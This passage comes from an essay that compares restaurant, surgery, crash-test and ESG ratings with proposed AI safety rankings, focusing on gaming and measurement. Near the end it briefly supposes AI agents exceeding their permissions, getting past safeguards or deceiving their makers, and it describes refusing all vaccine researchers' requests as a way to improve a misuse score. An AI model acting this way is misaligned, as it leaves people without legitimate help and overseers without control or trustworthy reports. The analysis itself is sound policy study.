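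The improvement was real but mostly limited to what the test measured. A tester could have prevented carmakers from protecting the driver better than the passenger by announcing that it would choose which side to test at random. A carmaker that ignored the passenger side would then have had an even chance of doing badly, instead of no chance. Hiding the attacks used in a test of AI safeguards works on the same principle.

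### Raters who disagree

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings grade companies on issues such as carbon emissions and board independence, mostly for investors. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared ratings from six prominent agencies, including KLD, MSCI and Sustainalytics. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

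If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that two agencies rank two companies in opposite orders about 32 per cent of the time. If both agencies are trying to measure the same thing, are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each would have a ranking accuracy, q, of about 80 per cent. If they share some mistakes, q would be lower.

Berg and colleagues fitted all the agencies' methods into one set of categories and traced the disagreement to three sources. Differences in scope, meaning what an agency includes, accounted for 38 per cent, and differences in the weight agencies gave each category accounted for only 6 per cent. The remaining 56 per cent came from measurement, where agencies assessed the same quality and reached different answers. For instance, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by counting lawsuits, and another by counting how many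 workers leave.

Arguments about AI safety rankings are often about weights, such as how much present-day harms should count relative to existential risk. If the ESG result also holds for AI, agreeing on weights would remove little of the disagreement. Judges would reduce it more by agreeing on what evidence shows that a company's safeguards work.

The study also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company affected the scores it gave that company in individual categories. This halo effect could occur in any panel whose members each grade several domains. The Future of Life Institute could check for this by having separate reviewers grade each domain without seeing the rest of a company's record.

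Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, because it would lock in an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They find some useful information in the scores despite the noise, especially about stock returns. In a later summary of the original study, Berg (2025) explains why the disagreement between agencies is likely to last. Agencies that rate debt can eventually see who failed to repay, but no single outcome could prove one ESG agency right.

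### Four questions about each rating

| Rating | Who acted on it | What was at stake | How to get a better grade without doing better | Could outcomes check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene | Diners | About $13,000 a year between an A and a B | Benefit from an inspector who rounds up to 90 | Only roughly, because a few outbreaks caused most hospital admissions |
| Heart surgery | Surgeons, referring doctors, insurers | A surgeon's reputation and supply of patients | Turn away the sickest patients | Yes, because about a third of elderly heart attack patients died within a year |
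| Corporate pollution | Managers and some investors | Reputation, and money from investors who avoid polluters | Report lower emissions | Partly, though companies report their own emissions |
| Car crashes | Buyers, insurers, carmakers | Sales and advertising | Strengthen only the side that is tested | Yes, because tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year |
| ESG | Investors | Demand for a company's shares | Disclose more of what the agency counts | No single outcome exists |
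| AI safety | Some recruits and customers, possibly governments | Unknown | Train for the tests, or keep a dangerous model internal | Yes for common faults, no for catastrophes |

AI safety rankings would have most in common with ESG ratings, which worked least well as a measure. Restaurant and car ratings offer the most encouraging evidence, but they differ from AI safety rankings in two important ways.

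Diners and car buyers have a selfish reason to use safety ratings that companies buying AI mostly lack. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade may get food poisoning, and a driver who buys a badly rated car may die in it. Crash ratings mostly measure how well a car protects the people inside it, and buyers have much less reason to pay for the safety of people in other cars. A catastrophe caused by AI would fall on everyone, so a company that chooses the safer developer bears all the drawbacks of its choice and gets almost none of the protection.

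According to Stanford GSB (2005), Leslie himself also cautioned that one grade wouldn't mean the same thing to all health insurance customers, because some want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price. He expected insurers to pursue the grade even where its criteria weren't ideal.

Even a response as strong as the one in Los Angeles might be too weak to stop AI developers from cutting corners. The gap between an A and a B was worth about 5 per cent of a restaurant's revenue, and a kitchen can usually earn an A with basic cleaning and a working refrigerator. The same percentage would be worth $1.5 billion a year to an AI developer with revenue of $30 billion. At that rate, it would take about 33 years to match the $50 billion that cutting corners was worth in the earlier example.

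The second difference is how often harm occurs. Suppose a rating cuts accidents by 20 per cent, and researchers compare equal periods before and after it began. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, they need about 350 accidents in the first period, even if every accident is independent. Los Angeles had about that many hospital admissions for food-related illness, between 309 and 431 a year, but they weren't independent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain in an earlier version of their study that a few outbreaks caused the vast majority of them.

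In the example of three AI developers with a combined 12.7 per cent chance of disaster each year, researchers would have to wait about 2,800 years for 350 disasters. Detecting the effect of a rating that halved the risk would still take about 370 years of data with the rating and 370 without it. Nobody will ever check a ranking of catastrophic risk by counting disasters.

### Findings that apply to AI developers

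The findings about gaming apply best to AI, because gaming doesn't depend on customers or frequent harm. It requires only that a firm knows more than whoever grades it and cares about the grade. Surgeons and carmakers met both conditions, and AI developers would too if the reward were large. Gaming doesn't require bad intentions either, since a surgeon who declines a risky operation can sincerely believe that declining is best for the patient.

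Just as a surgeon could improve their record by refusing very ill patients, an AI developer worried about its misuse score could refuse all requests from vaccine researchers. Its record would improve, but people whose work might have prevented an epidemic would lose the model's help. Tests of individual models would not detect this tactic.

Dranove and colleagues solved this problem by counting everyone who had a heart attack, not just the patients surgeons had accepted. Raters of AI developers could likewise start from every large model a developer has trained, released or not, and sample from all the requests the developer receives, including those it turns away.

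The evidence that poor ratings prompt more improvement than good ones is weaker, but it fits what AI companies have done so far. The polluters Chatterji and Toffel studied improved most where improvement was cheap, and AI companies have been readier to publish safety frameworks than to keep their promises to pause. But xAI got worse after a bad grade. A sponsor should probably expect a published ranking to bring cheap improvements quickly, and should save its money for encouraging more expensive ones.

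Carmakers' experience with crash tests is a good reason to keep changing the tests behind a safety ranking. Each new crash test exposed a weakness that the old tests had missed, and manufacturers then fixed it. If an AI ranking kept the same tests for five years, scores would probably rise steadily while becoming a worse and worse measure of safety.

Restaurant research also offers a partial solution to the lack of data on rare harms. Los Angeles had an average of 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases. Counting the milder cases gave Ho and colleagues far more data, which showed that the decline had little to do with the cards. AI researchers could also count small failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions or getting past a safeguard without doing damage, because there may be hundreds of these for every serious accident.

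This works for salmonella because the same bacteria cause both mild and fatal cases. No one knows whether small AI failures have the same causes as catastrophes. For example, a developer might train its agents never to delete the wrong file and still build one that deceives its makers about something more important.
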